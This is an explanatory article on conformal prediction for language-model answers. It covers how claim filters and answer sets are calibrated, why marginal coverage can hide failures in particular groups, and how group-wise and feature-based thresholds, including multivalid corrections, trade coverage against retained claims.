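# Choosing the groups and features for conditional coverage of language-model answers

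## What a coverage guarantee promises and where the conditioning variable enters

Large language models write fluent answers that mix true and false statements. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique introduced by Vladimir Vovk and colleagues in 1999, bounds the error rate of a predictive model's output without assuming anything about how the model works. It has two main uses with language models. A filter can delete doubtful statements from an answer until, with a stated probability, no false ones remain. A sampler can return several candidate answers, with a stated probability that at least one is correct. Coverage is the share of prompts for which the output meets the relevant condition. The user picks the target coverage, written 1 − α, where α is the permitted failure rate, so α = 0.1 means a target of 90%.

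That 90% is an average over all the prompts people send. It can hold even if coverage fails far more than one time in ten for some kinds of question, such as those about obscure people or in a less common language. Statisticians have built stronger guarantees that hold within chosen groups of prompts or along chosen features of them. Such a group label or feature is called a conditioning variable. Almost any variable is mathematically allowed, so someone has to choose, and a poor choice can give a valid but useless guarantee.

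### From claim scores to a threshold

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use a language model to split an answer into short claims and give each one a claim score, which should be higher when the claim is more likely to be true. One of their scores is close to a count of how many of five more sampled answers to the same question contain the claim. A filter then keeps every claim that scores at or above a threshold and deletes the rest.

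Suppose an answer about a novelist breaks into five claims with scores 0.95, 0.85, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and a fact-checker finds the third and fifth false. Any threshold above 0.70 removes both false claims, but it also removes the fourth claim, which is true but scored lower than the third. A threshold of 0.80, for example, keeps only the first two claims, both true. A threshold of 0.70 or below keeps at least one false claim, so the conformity score of this prompt is 0.70. In general, the conformity score is the lower limit of the thresholds at which the filter keeps no false claim.

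This number depends only on the highest-scoring false claim. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, object that calibration then depends on the error in a single worst-case score. Their filter goes through the claims from most to least credible, multiplying their scores together, and stops when the product gets too small. This changes the conformity score but not the next step.

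That step requires a calibration set of n prompts whose answers someone has already checked. The procedure computes a conformity score for each, sorts the scores, and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 prompts and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest. The filter applies this same threshold to every new answer. The procedure is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the calibration data separate from the data used to build the scores.

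The rule works because of exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the calibration prompts and the new prompt would not change their joint distribution. If it holds, the new prompt's unobserved conformity score is equally likely to occupy any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it falls at or below the 90th smallest calibration score with probability 90/100. Mohri and Hashimoto prove that coverage is at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) when there are no ties and deleting further claims never makes a correct output incorrect. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool. Prompts from a service whose users change their habits over time may well not be exchangeable. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) list this as a limitation of their method in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal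 prediction methods*.

An answer with every claim removed contains no false claim, so it counts as covered. When the calibration set is so small that the required rank exceeds n, the threshold is infinite and the filter deletes everything. At α = 0.1, this happens with eight prompts or fewer. Coverage therefore means little without claim retention, the share of claims that survive. On short biographies by GPT-4, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of answers free of false claims from roughly a quarter to about 80%, but the filtering removed around half of the claims.

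The probability also averages over the calibration set, as well as over the new prompt. Someone who calibrates once on an unlucky sample keeps the threshold that sample produced. The same experiments used 50 hand-labelled prompts per dataset and split them in half 1,000 times. The measured share of correct outputs had a standard deviation of about 0.09 across splits.

The set-valued version uses the same method. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, sample several candidate answers to a prompt and have a separate verifier score them, with lower scores for better answers. They keep every candidate that scores at or below the threshold. The conformity score, which they call the success score, is the lowest score among the correct candidates. If the verifier gives 0.1 to a wrong answer and 0.2 to the only correct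 one, the success score is 0.2, and any threshold of 0.2 or higher puts a correct answer in the set. If no sampled answer is correct, no threshold can put one in the set. A higher threshold makes the claim filter stricter and the answer set larger, but in both cases the output meets its requirement once the threshold reaches the prompt's conformity score. Everything below applies to both versions.

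### What the average conceals

Suppose 80% of prompts are easy and the filter covers 95% of them, while the other 20% are hard and it covers 70% of those. Marginal coverage, the average over all prompts, is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which exactly meets a 90% guarantee. Out of 1,000 prompts, 100 fail, and 60 of those failures are among the 200 hard prompts. Someone who asks only hard questions sees a 30% failure rate, three times the permitted rate, but marginal coverage alone doesn't show this.

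Even before language models, researchers worried that a predictor could meet its overall guarantee while serving some groups worse than others. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, imagines a predictor with a stated error rate of 5% that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both could be unhappy with that description. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients but for none of those under 25. This satisfies the guarantee as long as the under-25s make up no more than 5% of patients. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, found a milder case in real model output when they calibrated one threshold jointly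 on answers about inventions and landmarks. Overall coverage was on target, but coverage for inventions was above the target and coverage for landmarks was below it.

The single threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of all the pooled conformity scores. If one group's scores run higher than the rest, more than a tenth of them lie above the threshold, and each of those is a failure. So a conditioning variable can expose a coverage gap, meaning a difference between a group's actual coverage and the target, only if the upper end of the conformity scores shifts with that variable.

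Coverage is different from how often the model is wrong, because only false claims with high scores reduce it. A model might make twice as many mistakes about minor painters as about famous ones, but if those mistakes all get low claim scores, the filter removes them and they don't reduce coverage for minor painters.

### Why nobody can cover every single prompt

Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual prompt without assumptions about the distribution of the data. If a method covers every input with probability 1 − α, whatever the distribution, then at inputs that have zero probability of appearing twice, each possible label must enter the prediction set with probability at least 1 − α. With a hundred possible labels and a 90% target, the set at such an input contains at least 90 labels on average. When the method predicts a number, the set has infinite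 length with probability at least 1 − α.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the intuition by comparing two possible relations between input and outcome. One is smooth, and the other is identical except for a sudden spike at a single point. The data almost certainly contain nothing at that point, so they look the same in both cases, and a method that must be right in either case has to allow for the spike. Similarly, for a claim filter, every claim in the answer to any given prompt could be false, and calibration data from other prompts cannot rule this out. A filter that guarantees coverage at each prompt must therefore return an empty answer at least nine times in ten for each one.

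The figure of nine in ten barely changes for rare prompts, even though text is discrete and every prompt therefore has some positive probability of recurring. The figure drops by at most the number of calibration prompts times the probability of the prompt in question. For a prompt with a probability of one in a million and a calibration set of 1,000, the drop is at most a tenth of a percentage point. The exception, which Vovk notes, is an input common enough to appear many times in the calibration data. A help desk that receives the same twenty questions all day could calibrate each one separately.

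A weaker requirement is coverage inside every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population, however its boundaries are drawn. For a target of 1 − α, a crude way to meet it is to run the ordinary method at the stricter level 1 − αδ. With a 95% target and subgroups of at least 10%, the intervals must be built for 99.5% coverage. Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better, so this requirement is also impractical. Useful guarantees become possible when the class of subgroups is restricted, for instance to people who resemble each other on some measure. How much wider the intervals must be then depends on how complex the class is.

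Someone therefore has to list the variables. The 2026 paper *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* names the two main ways researchers partly get around the impossibility result: guarantees for separate groups, and guarantees weighted by functions of the input.

### A separate threshold for each group

The first way, called Mondrian conformal prediction, is to sort prompts into non-overlapping groups and calibrate each group separately. For a group with n_k calibration prompts, the threshold is the ⌈(n_k + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of that group's conformity scores. A new prompt gets the threshold of its group. Vovk proved that, given exchangeability, the error rate within each group stays at or below α. Noh and colleagues apply this result to claim filtering.

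In the example of easy and hard prompts, a calibration set of 1,000 would contain about 800 easy prompts and 200 hard ones. With those counts, the easy group's threshold is its 721st smallest score, and the hard group's is its 181st smallest. The hard group's threshold is higher than the single threshold for all prompts, so hard answers lose more claims, while the easy group's is lower, so easy answers keep some claims that the single threshold would have removed.

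Each group needs about 1/α calibration prompts before its threshold is finite. With nine prompts and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the nine scores, so one unusual answer can determine how much text everyone in the group sees. The guarantee still holds, but it can be of little use. Noh and colleagues similarly note that small groups keep their coverage, though with more conservative thresholds and less text retained.

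Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the groups must also be fixed independently of the calibration data or built from the separate data used to construct the scores. If someone looks at which calibration prompts failed and then draws a group around them, the exchangeability argument no longer applies.

### A threshold that varies with features

Separate thresholds do not suit a variable like page views or question length, which has no natural groups, and they do not allow a prompt to belong to two groups at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, removed both restrictions. They begin from the pinball loss, a lopsided penalty for setting a threshold θ when the score turns out to be S:

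(1 − α)(S − θ) if S ≥ θ, and α(θ − S) if S < θ.

At α = 0.1, the penalty per unit is nine times as large for a threshold that is too low as for one that is too high. The constant threshold that minimises the total penalty over a set of scores is therefore their 90th percentile. Split conformal prediction amounts to this minimisation, with a small correction for the unseen score of the new prompt. Quantile regression minimises the same penalty but replaces the constant with a formula. Gibbs and colleagues use the formula Φ(X)ᵀβ, where X is what is known about the prompt, the feature map Φ(X) is the list of conditioning variables, and β is a list of weights fitted by the regression.

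The correction here requires including the new prompt in the regression, but its conformity score is unknown. One therefore inserts a guess for the score, fits the weights, and checks whether the guess is at or below the fitted threshold for that prompt. The largest guess that passes becomes the cutoff. This treats the new prompt the same way as the calibration prompts, so the exchangeability argument still applies. In simulations by Gibbs and colleagues, ordinary quantile regression without this step fell noticeably short of its target coverage when there were five or ten features for every hundred calibration points.

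What comes out is a guarantee of the form

E[f(X)(1{covered} − (1 − α))] = 0 for every f in the chosen class,

where the class contains all weighted sums of the features in Φ(X). The term 1{covered} equals 1 when the output meets its promise and 0 when it does not. The bracket is thus +α for a success and −(1 − α) for a failure, and the function f decides how much each prompt counts towards the balance.

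Different choices of f give back the familiar guarantees:

- If f is the constant 1, the equation reduces to P(covered) = 1 − α, which is marginal coverage.
- If f is a group indicator, equal to 1 for prompts in group G and 0 elsewhere, only the prompts in G count. Dividing by the probability of G gives P(covered | X in G) = 1 − α, which is group-conditional coverage.

In the example of easy and hard prompts, under the single threshold, the hard group contributes 0.2 × (0.70 − 0.90) = −0.04 and the easy group contributes 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.90) = +0.04. With a constant f, the two cancel. If the class includes the hard-prompt indicator, the equation must also hold for the hard group alone. The −0.04 violates it, so the regression has to raise the threshold for hard prompts. When the groups do not overlap and each has its own indicator, the regression splits into one problem per group, which is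 equivalent to setting a separate threshold for each.

Groups may also overlap. Indicators for medical questions and for questions in Spanish give coverage for each of those groups, but not for medical questions in Spanish unless that combination has its own indicator.

Including a numerical feature in Φ(X) does not guarantee correct coverage at each value of that feature. Suppose Φ(X) contains a constant and the length of the question. The equation then requires coverage to be correct on average and to have no linear correlation with length. With a 90% target, coverage could still be 80% for the shortest quarter of questions, 100% for the middle half and 80% for the longest quarter. If the short and long quarters are equally far from the average length, both conditions hold, yet half of all questions are in groups that fail at twice the permitted rate. Controlling coverage at particular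 lengths requires adding length bins or nonlinear functions of length to Φ(X).

Each added group or feature uses up calibration data. For non-randomised thresholds and continuous scores, Gibbs and colleagues show that coverage in a group G lies between 1 − α and 1 − α plus the number of groups divided by (n + 1)P(G). With 1,000 calibration prompts and five groups, a group that holds a fifth of the prompts can exceed its target by at most 2.5 percentage points. With twenty groups and a group that holds a twentieth, the margin is 40 points, too wide to be informative. Actual over-coverage may be much smaller, and for groups that do not overlap, the separate-threshold argument gives a far tighter bound. But the general bound loosens as groups are added, and with more features than calibration prompts, the regression can fit every score perfectly and the threshold becomes infinite.

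Guaranteeing coverage of exactly 90%, rather than at least 90%, needs a randomised threshold. With 12 calibration prompts, for example, setting the threshold at the 12th smallest score gives coverage of 12/13, or 92.3%, and setting it at the 11th gives 84.6%, so no single rank gives 90%. Using the 12th with probability 0.7 and the 11th with probability 0.3 gives exactly 90%. Cherian and colleagues use this kind of randomised threshold, developed for regression, when they apply the method to language models and test it on medical answers and biographies. The drawback is that the method can remove different claims from the same answer on two runs.

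A threshold can vary from prompt to prompt without providing a conditional guarantee. Rubashevskii and colleagues use each prompt's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, to predict how high its conformity score will be. They divide the scores by that prediction and calibrate one cutoff for the ratios. This improved coverage across categories in their experiments, but the theorem behind the method guarantees only marginal coverage, so coverage can still fall short for kinds of prompts where the prediction is poor. With the method of Gibbs and colleagues, a listed group keeps its coverage however poor the underlying scores are, but poor scores reduce retention.

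### Features of the answer as well as the question

So far X has stood for what we know about the prompt, but it can also include the response. Cherian and colleagues define their features as functions of both, and the grouping function of Noh and colleagues takes the prompt and the claims in the answer. Because the filter runs after the model has written its answer, X can include the number of claims, the length of the text or the average claim score, computed the same way for new and calibration prompts. X cannot depend on whether the claims are true, because we know that only for the calibration prompts. If we defined a group as "answers with two or more false claims", we could not tell whether a new answer belonged to it, and so would not know which threshold to use.

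A guarantee conditioned on the response applies to a group of answers from one model. For example, 90% coverage among answers with more than twenty claims describes only that model's long answers. A user cannot tell before asking whether a question's answer will fall in that group. With a new version of the model, answers to the same questions may fall in different groups, in which case the old calibration set no longer applies.

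## When a grouping exposes a coverage failure

### Comparing upper quantiles

Under a single threshold τ, coverage in a group g is F_g(τ), the share of the group's conformity scores at or below τ. Let q_g be the group's 1 − α quantile, the lowest threshold that would cover a share 1 − α of its prompts. The group's coverage falls below the target of 1 − α exactly when q_g is above τ. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* for a threshold computed from a very large sample. Their data are medical, but the argument works for any kind of score.

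With a 90% target, the only differences between groups' scores that matter are those at the 90th percentile. Half of one group's scores might be near zero while most of another's are in the middle of the range, but if both groups have a 90th percentile of 0.8, a threshold of 0.8 covers 90% of each.

Laplante (2026) proves in *A Post-Processing Conformal Prediction Approach for Conditional Coverage via Pivotal Scores* that, with independent draws, coverage is the same for every input at every target level if and only if the distribution of scores does not depend on the input's features. The coverage gap for one kind of input is at most the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical distance between its cumulative score distribution and the overall one. The two distributions may differ most near the median, though, so a large distance does not prove that there is a gap at the 90% level.

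Zhong and colleagues forecast brain and cognitive measurements for people in two Alzheimer's studies, using one pooled threshold. Coverage was 6.1 percentage points below the target on average for high-risk groups defined by genes or disease severity. There was no average shortfall for high-risk groups defined by sex, age, education or race, although coverage was sometimes below the target for some of them, such as people aged 80 and over. Among groups with plenty of data, coverage tended to be lower when the group's own quantile was higher relative to the pooled one (correlation −0.83).

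### Why the less accurate group may be the better covered one

Take two topics with 100 answers each and one threshold for both:

| | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a false claim before filtering | 40 | 20 |
| Of these, answers from which the filter removes every false claim | 35 | 5 |
| Answers that still contain a false claim | 5 | 15 |
| Coverage | 95% | 85% |

Topic A has twice as many answers with a false claim, but only topic B misses a 90% coverage target. The false claims in topic B have higher scores, so more of them pass the filter. A group's failure rate is the share of its answers that contain a false claim, multiplied by the share of those answers in which a false claim survives the filter. Accuracy measures only the first share. The failure rate is 40% × 12.5% = 5% for topic A and 20% × 75% = 15% for topic B.

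An answer without false claims passes at any threshold, so it has the lowest possible conformity score. Topic A has 60 such answers and topic B has 80, but coverage depends on how many scores lie above τ. Someone who looked only at error rates might tighten the filter for topic A. That would remove more of topic A's text without fixing any of the 15 failures in topic B.

*Conformal Prediction with Learned Features* (Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani, 2024) gives a cleaner example. An input x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the outcome is x plus random noise, with variance 1 when x is negative and variance 2 otherwise. The best prediction is x itself, so knowing its sign doesn't improve the prediction. But with a single threshold, coverage depends only on the sign. A threshold that covers 90% overall covers about 96% of the negative inputs and 84% of the positive ones.

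Scores can also differ between groups of equal accuracy in real systems. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 digital-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial interfaces that choose from a fixed list of intents, and counted how often the model's confidence in its top choice reached 0.9. After they reweighted every language to 75% correct answers, English still reached the threshold 6.9 to 9.0 percentage points more often than the average language. This rate is the share of requests handled automatically, not coverage as defined here. In a claim filter, low scores on true claims would reduce retention, not coverage.

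### The average gap

Write π_g for the share of prompts in group g and c_g for the group's coverage. If every prompt belongs to exactly one group, then

Σ π_g c_g = marginal coverage.

When marginal coverage is exactly on target, positive and negative gaps cancel, as they did for the easy and hard prompts. Taking absolute values prevents this and gives the average gap:

Σ π_g |c_g − (1 − α)|.

For topics A and B, it is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 5 percentage points, half from coverage above the target and half from coverage below it.

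The identity also implies that coverage can fall far below the target only in groups that make up a small share of prompts. Coverage in the other groups can be at most 100%, which is α above the target, so a group with share π can fall short by at most α(1 − π)/π. With a 90% target, a group that makes up 80% of prompts can fall short by at most 2.5 percentage points, while a group that makes up 20% can fall short by up to 40.

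The weights matter for the same reason. Suppose the target is 90% coverage, and 95% of prompts have 91% coverage while the other 5% have 71%. The average gap, weighted by group size, is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 percentage points. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, count every group equally, which would give 10 points here. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, add the weights so that the result estimates the deviation for a typical input. Neither average shows that coverage fails for 29% of prompts in the small group, so it helps to report the worst group's coverage as well.

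Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, use a different weighting to decide which group's threshold to correct first. They multiply the squared gap by the group's share. In this example, that gives about 18 for the small group and 1 for the large one, so the small group comes first.

### Merging and splitting groups

Merging topics A and B gives a group with 90% coverage and a gap of zero, although 15% of answers on topic B still fail. Merging groups never increases the average gap, and it reduces the gap whenever it combines a group above the target with one below. A small average gap may therefore mean only that the groups are poorly chosen.

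Braun and colleagues simulated inputs with eight features, only one of which affected how noisy the outcome was. Coverage deviated from the target by 9.8 points on average. Grouping the inputs with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, gave an average gap of only 1.6 points, because each cluster mixed inputs with different values of the one feature that mattered. The same procedure gave 1.4 points, purely by chance, on prediction sets whose coverage was on target for every input, so the clusters barely distinguished a serious failure from none.

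Splitting topic A into two subtopics with identical score distributions reveals no new coverage failure. Each subtopic has 95% coverage, so the average gap stays the same. Separate thresholds for the subtopics would be estimates of the same value, each based on half the data.

Setting a separate threshold for each group can widen the differences in coverage between groups. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compares 12 groups defined by race and education, with a 90% coverage target. With a single threshold for all groups, coverage ranged from 86.7% to 92.3%. Separate thresholds raised coverage in the lowest group to 92.5%, but they also raised it in groups already above the target, and the spread between groups widened.

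Separate thresholds perform even worse when groups are very small. Ding and colleagues tested prediction sets on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, and grouped the images by correct label. With ten calibration images per label, a single threshold produced sets of 1.9 labels on average. Separate thresholds produced sets of 354 labels on average, and the average coverage gap still rose from 5.2 to 7.7 points.

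Their solution was to merge labels whose scores had similar quantiles. With 50 images per label, the results were:

| Thresholds | Average gap (points) | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|
| One for all labels | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| One per label | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| One per cluster of similar labels | 3.1 | 2.6 |

Ding and colleagues also prove that if the score distributions of any two labels in a cluster differ by at most ε in Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, each label's coverage is at least 1 − α − ε. Groups with similar score distributions can therefore be merged safely, even if they have nothing else in common.

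### Why a good grouping for one system may not suit another

The quantiles q_g depend on the model's answers, how those answers are scored, and the target level. Changing any of these can change which groups fail.

Noh and colleagues showed this for claim filtering. They applied one threshold with an 80% target to medical answers and to biographies, then measured coverage in different groups. The average gaps below weight the three groups in each row equally.

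| Answers | Grouping | Coverage by group | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Type of question | 81%, 80%, 79% | 0.7 |
| Medical | Estimated risk of false claims (low, medium, high) | 84%, 83%, 73% | 4.7 |
| Biographies | Estimated risk of false claims (low, medium, high) | 81%, 81%, 81% | 1.0 |
| Biographies | Page views (low, medium, high) | 74%, 84%, 85% | 5.0 |

The risk grouping exposes a clear failure in the medical answers but almost nothing in the biographies. Anyone who tested it only on biographies would have dismissed it and might have missed the medical problem.

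Changing the score can matter just as much. On ImageNet, Ding and colleagues replaced a score based on the correct label's probability with one that also adds the probabilities of the labels ranked above it. With the same classifier and a single threshold, the average gap fell from 5.2 to 2.6 points, but the sets grew from two labels to about 26.

Whether a grouping exposes a coverage failure can depend on the target level, because two groups' score distributions can cross. In one of the two Alzheimer's studies, people aged 80 and over had 85.4% coverage with a 90% target but 97.1% with a 95% target. The group had only 103 visits, so chance may explain part of this difference. In the medical answers tested by Noh and colleagues, the high-risk group fell 7 points short of an 80% target, 2 points short of a 90% target and 1 point short of a 95% target.

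Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-6-luna reached the confidence threshold more often in Swahili (36%) than in Javanese (27%). The order was reversed for the Microsoft model (41% in Swahili, 47% in Javanese) and the Perplexity model (48% in Swahili, 55% in Javanese). These are again shares of requests handled automatically, but they show that the weakest language can differ between models. A list of vulnerable groups therefore needs to be rechecked when the model changes.

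### Searching for groups directly

Useful groups have different quantiles, so an algorithm can look for them in the scores. Kiyani and colleagues' method fixes the number of groups, m, and alternates between two steps. It sets each group's threshold to the 1 − α quantile of the group's scores, and it trains a model, such as a neural network, to assign each input to the group whose threshold gives it the lowest pinball loss. More groups allow a closer fit but leave less data for each threshold. Kiyani and colleagues prove an error bound in which one term shrinks in proportion to 1/√m and another grows with m.

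One experiment tested the method on simulated data in which ten yes-or-no features affected the noise. A rival method used a predefined list of groups based on only nine of the features, and its coverage was worse in the groups defined by the tenth. The method with learned groups covered these too. The experiment used 50,000 calibration points, far more than most collections of fact-checked answers contain. Because the method learns its groups from the calibration data, its coverage guarantee is approximate.

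*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) extends the same reasoning to thresholds that vary with features. It relates the average deviation from target coverage to the error in estimating the conditional quantile of the score, so a feature is worth adding to Φ(X) if it helps predict that quantile.

Braun and colleagues test this without choosing group boundaries. They train a classifier to predict from the features whether an output will be covered, then evaluate it on held-out data. If it beats the constant prediction 1 − α, coverage depends on those features. In the simulation where clustering found a gap of 1.6 points, this method found a gap of 9.1 points, and the true gap was 9.8. If the classifier doesn't beat the constant prediction, coverage may still depend on the features, since a better classifier might detect the dependence.

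A compromise is to search within a list of attributes that people already care about. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups* (2024) describes a method that selects, for each new input, which of several sensitive attributes need equalised coverage. The groups keep their ordinary names, but the method can find only failures in groups defined by the listed attributes.

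### Four questions for each candidate

The sections that follow put the same questions to every conditioning variable:

1. Can the system compute it for a new prompt? A topic label that an annotator wrote by hand for the calibration prompts is no help unless some rule or classifier can assign the same labels to new prompts.

2. Does it separate the upper quantiles of the conformity scores? This needs checking with the model, claim score and target level actually in use. A difference in accuracy is not enough.

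3. Does it mean something to a user or auditor? People can understand a promise about medical questions or questions in Swahili, but not one about region 17 of a learned partition. Conversely, a variable that shows no gap may still be worth reporting. An auditor may need evidence that biographies of women and men have equal coverage, even if the answer turns out to be yes.

4. What does it cost in retained claims? Bringing topic B up to 90% means raising its threshold until five more answers pass. The higher threshold applies to all 100 answers, so it can also delete true claims from the 80 that had no errors to begin with. Topic A gets some claims back in exchange. Cherian and colleagues saw this trade in their biographies, where equal coverage meant keeping more claims about popular subjects and fewer about obscure ones. In the Alzheimer's data, Zhong and colleagues raised coverage for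 the most impaired patients from 82.5% to 90%, but the prediction bands became about twice as wide.

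## Annotated topics, sources and personal attributes

Many groups that people care about already have names, such as medical questions, biographies of women or questions about chemistry. It is simple to turn a label like this into a conditioning variable by giving each of its values its own group indicator, but labelling the next prompt is harder.

### Who labels a new prompt

| Label | Who assigned it to the calibration prompts | What a new prompt needs |
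|---|---|---|
| Type of medical question | A keyword rule | The same rule |
| Nationality or gender of a biography's subject | Editors of Wikidata, a free online database | A correct match between the name and an entry |
| Exam subject | Compilers of the benchmark | A user or application that names the subject |
| Academic field of an expert's question | The dataset's metadata | A user who picks the field, or a classifier that guesses it |
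| Source dataset | Whoever merged the datasets | No equivalent exists |

A keyword rule is the easiest to apply to new prompts, but it can be ambiguous. Noh and colleagues sorted medical questions into requests for information (with words like "symptom"), requests for interpretation ("should I worry") and requests for guidance ("should I"). The question "Should I worry about this symptom?" matches all three, so its group depends on which phrase the rule checks first. The guarantee still holds as long as the order of checks is the same for calibration and new prompts, though the group's name becomes a little misleading.

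With a classifier, the guarantee applies to the groups it predicts, which may differ from the true ones.

### Biographies in 77 groups

Liu and Wu tested personal attributes on 8,541 people from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, keeping only people with a Wikidata entry. Two small open models from 2023, Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote a biography of each person. Llama 2 then split the biographies into claims, about 24 per person for its own biographies and 35 for Mistral's, and helped check the claims against Wikipedia.

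Five attributes came from Wikidata:

- the number of properties in the person's entry (under 25, 25–49, 50–99, or 100 and over), a rough proxy for how much information about them exists online;
- nationality, in four world regions;
- sex or gender;
- whether the entry lists a sport;
- whether the entry has an ID from IMDb, the film and television database.

Liu and Wu formed 77 groups from single attribute values, such as "women", and pairs of values, such as "women with a listed sport". They left out groups that made up less than 5% of the test set.

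They calibrated on 80% of the people and tested on the rest, in ten random splits, with targets from 50% to 90%. Methods that ignored the groups had almost no marginal coverage error, but their average absolute coverage gap across groups reached about 10 percentage points in some settings.

Coverage gaps range up to ten points. With a 90% target, a single threshold and claim scores based on agreement between repeated answers, the groups that later gained most from correction had gaps of only 2.6 to 4.3 points. Some of that is noise, since the smallest groups had about 85 people in the test set, and a group that size would miss the target by 2.6 points in a typical split even if its true coverage were exactly 90%.

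### When every single attribute looks fine

Groups based on several attributes overlap, and checking each attribute alone can miss a failure. Suppose the target is 90% and each of the four inner cells below holds a quarter of all prompts:

| Coverage | Athletes | Non-athletes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Men | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Women who are not athletes and men who are athletes get false claims at twice the permitted rate, but an auditor who checks women, men, athletes and non-athletes separately finds nothing wrong.

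A regression with one indicator per attribute value will not fix this, because its balance equations already hold. It can add one amount to the threshold for women and another for athletes, but it cannot raise the threshold in just the two failing cells. Doing that requires an additional indicator for a combination, such as women who are athletes.

Checking coverage for every pair of attributes can still miss failures in combinations of three. With three yes-or-no attributes, all eight combinations might be equally common. If coverage is 100% for people with an even number of yeses and 80% for people with an odd number, every pair of values has 90% coverage, but half of the three-way combinations have only 80%.

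Giving every full combination of attributes its own threshold is also impractical. Liu and Wu's five attributes have 128 combinations, counting two values for gender. Their roughly 6,800 calibration biographies would average 53 per combination, with far fewer for the rare ones.

### Two ways to correct overlapping groups

Methods that aim for correct coverage in many overlapping groups at once are called multivalid. Liu and Wu adapted two of them from work by Christopher Jung and colleagues. One repeatedly patches the worst group:

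1. Give every biography the ordinary single threshold.
2. Measure coverage in each group, and find the group with the largest squared gap multiplied by its share of the data.
3. Compute the 1 − α quantile of that group's own conformity scores, and make it the new threshold for everyone in the group.
4. Measure all the groups again and repeat. Stop when the largest weighted gap no longer shrinks, or after 100 rounds.

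Someone who belongs to several patched groups keeps the threshold from the latest patch. If the algorithm patches athletes and then women, female athletes lose the threshold they got as athletes. This may reopen the gap for athletes, so every round has to recheck every group. Liu and Wu replaced the standard stopping rule, which they found too cautious, and so gave up the formal proof that comes with that rule.

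The other method, quantile regression, adjusts for all the groups together. Biographies contain different numbers of claims, so Liu and Wu stretch or squeeze each list of claim scores to 25 numbers. They then predict the conformity score from those numbers and an indicator for each attribute value. The fitted formula gives each biography its threshold. To save computation, they leave pairs of attributes out of the regression but still test on pairs, so a failure like the one in the table above could remain.

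They skipped Gibbs and colleagues' correction for the new prompt's unknown score. This should matter little because they had thousands of calibration biographies and only about 40 features.

The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, before and after each correction. The target is 90%, and the claim scores are again based on agreement between repeated answers.

| Method | Model | Five groups that gained most | Five groups that gained least |
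|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | Llama | 3.3 → 1.8 | 2.3 → 2.9 |
| Patching | Mistral | 3.6 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 2.3 |
| Regression | Llama | 5.8 → 1.9 | 1.8 → 2.7 |
| Regression | Mistral | 7.3 → 1.7 | 2.0 → 3.0 |

Regression seems to help more, but its baseline, a regression on claim scores alone, had larger group gaps than a single threshold. After correction, the two methods were about equally good. Picking out the groups that gained most also exaggerates the benefit of both methods. The average over all groups is a fairer measure, and it improved for both models, all three kinds of claim score and every target. The number of claims kept per biography hardly changed.

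Neither method helped on a smaller set of 683 people. Only 546 of them were available for calibration, so a group that made up 5% of the set had about 27 people to calibrate on.

Of the 20 groups that gained the most (five in each row of the table), 18 involved the number of Wikidata properties. Gender, probably the first thing an auditor would ask about, mattered much less on its own. Mistral's biographies of women were only 1.4 points off target under a single threshold, and patching increased the gap to 1.9.

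The fact-checking relied on Wikipedia, so a true claim about someone with a short article may have no support there and be counted as false. Some of the apparent failure for people with few properties could therefore come from errors in the checking.

The labels improved the scores of individual claims more than they improved coverage. Those scores are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims with a score of 0.8 are true. For Llama, a standard correction fitted to all claims left a typical error of about 1.5 points overall but 24 points in the worst group. Adding the group labels cut the worst group's error to about 8 points. Liu and Wu suggest that coverage improved less because it had less calibration data. Each biography supplies one conformity score but two dozen claims.

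Noh and colleagues later tested a stricter multivalid method, which also requires correct coverage at different threshold levels. On biographies with an 80% target, it met the target in all three of their risk groups but kept only 3% to 11% of the claims. Their method, with a separate threshold for each group, kept 40% to 45%. The extra requirements cannot explain the whole difference, because a single threshold without them kept only about 2%.

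### Labels in later tests

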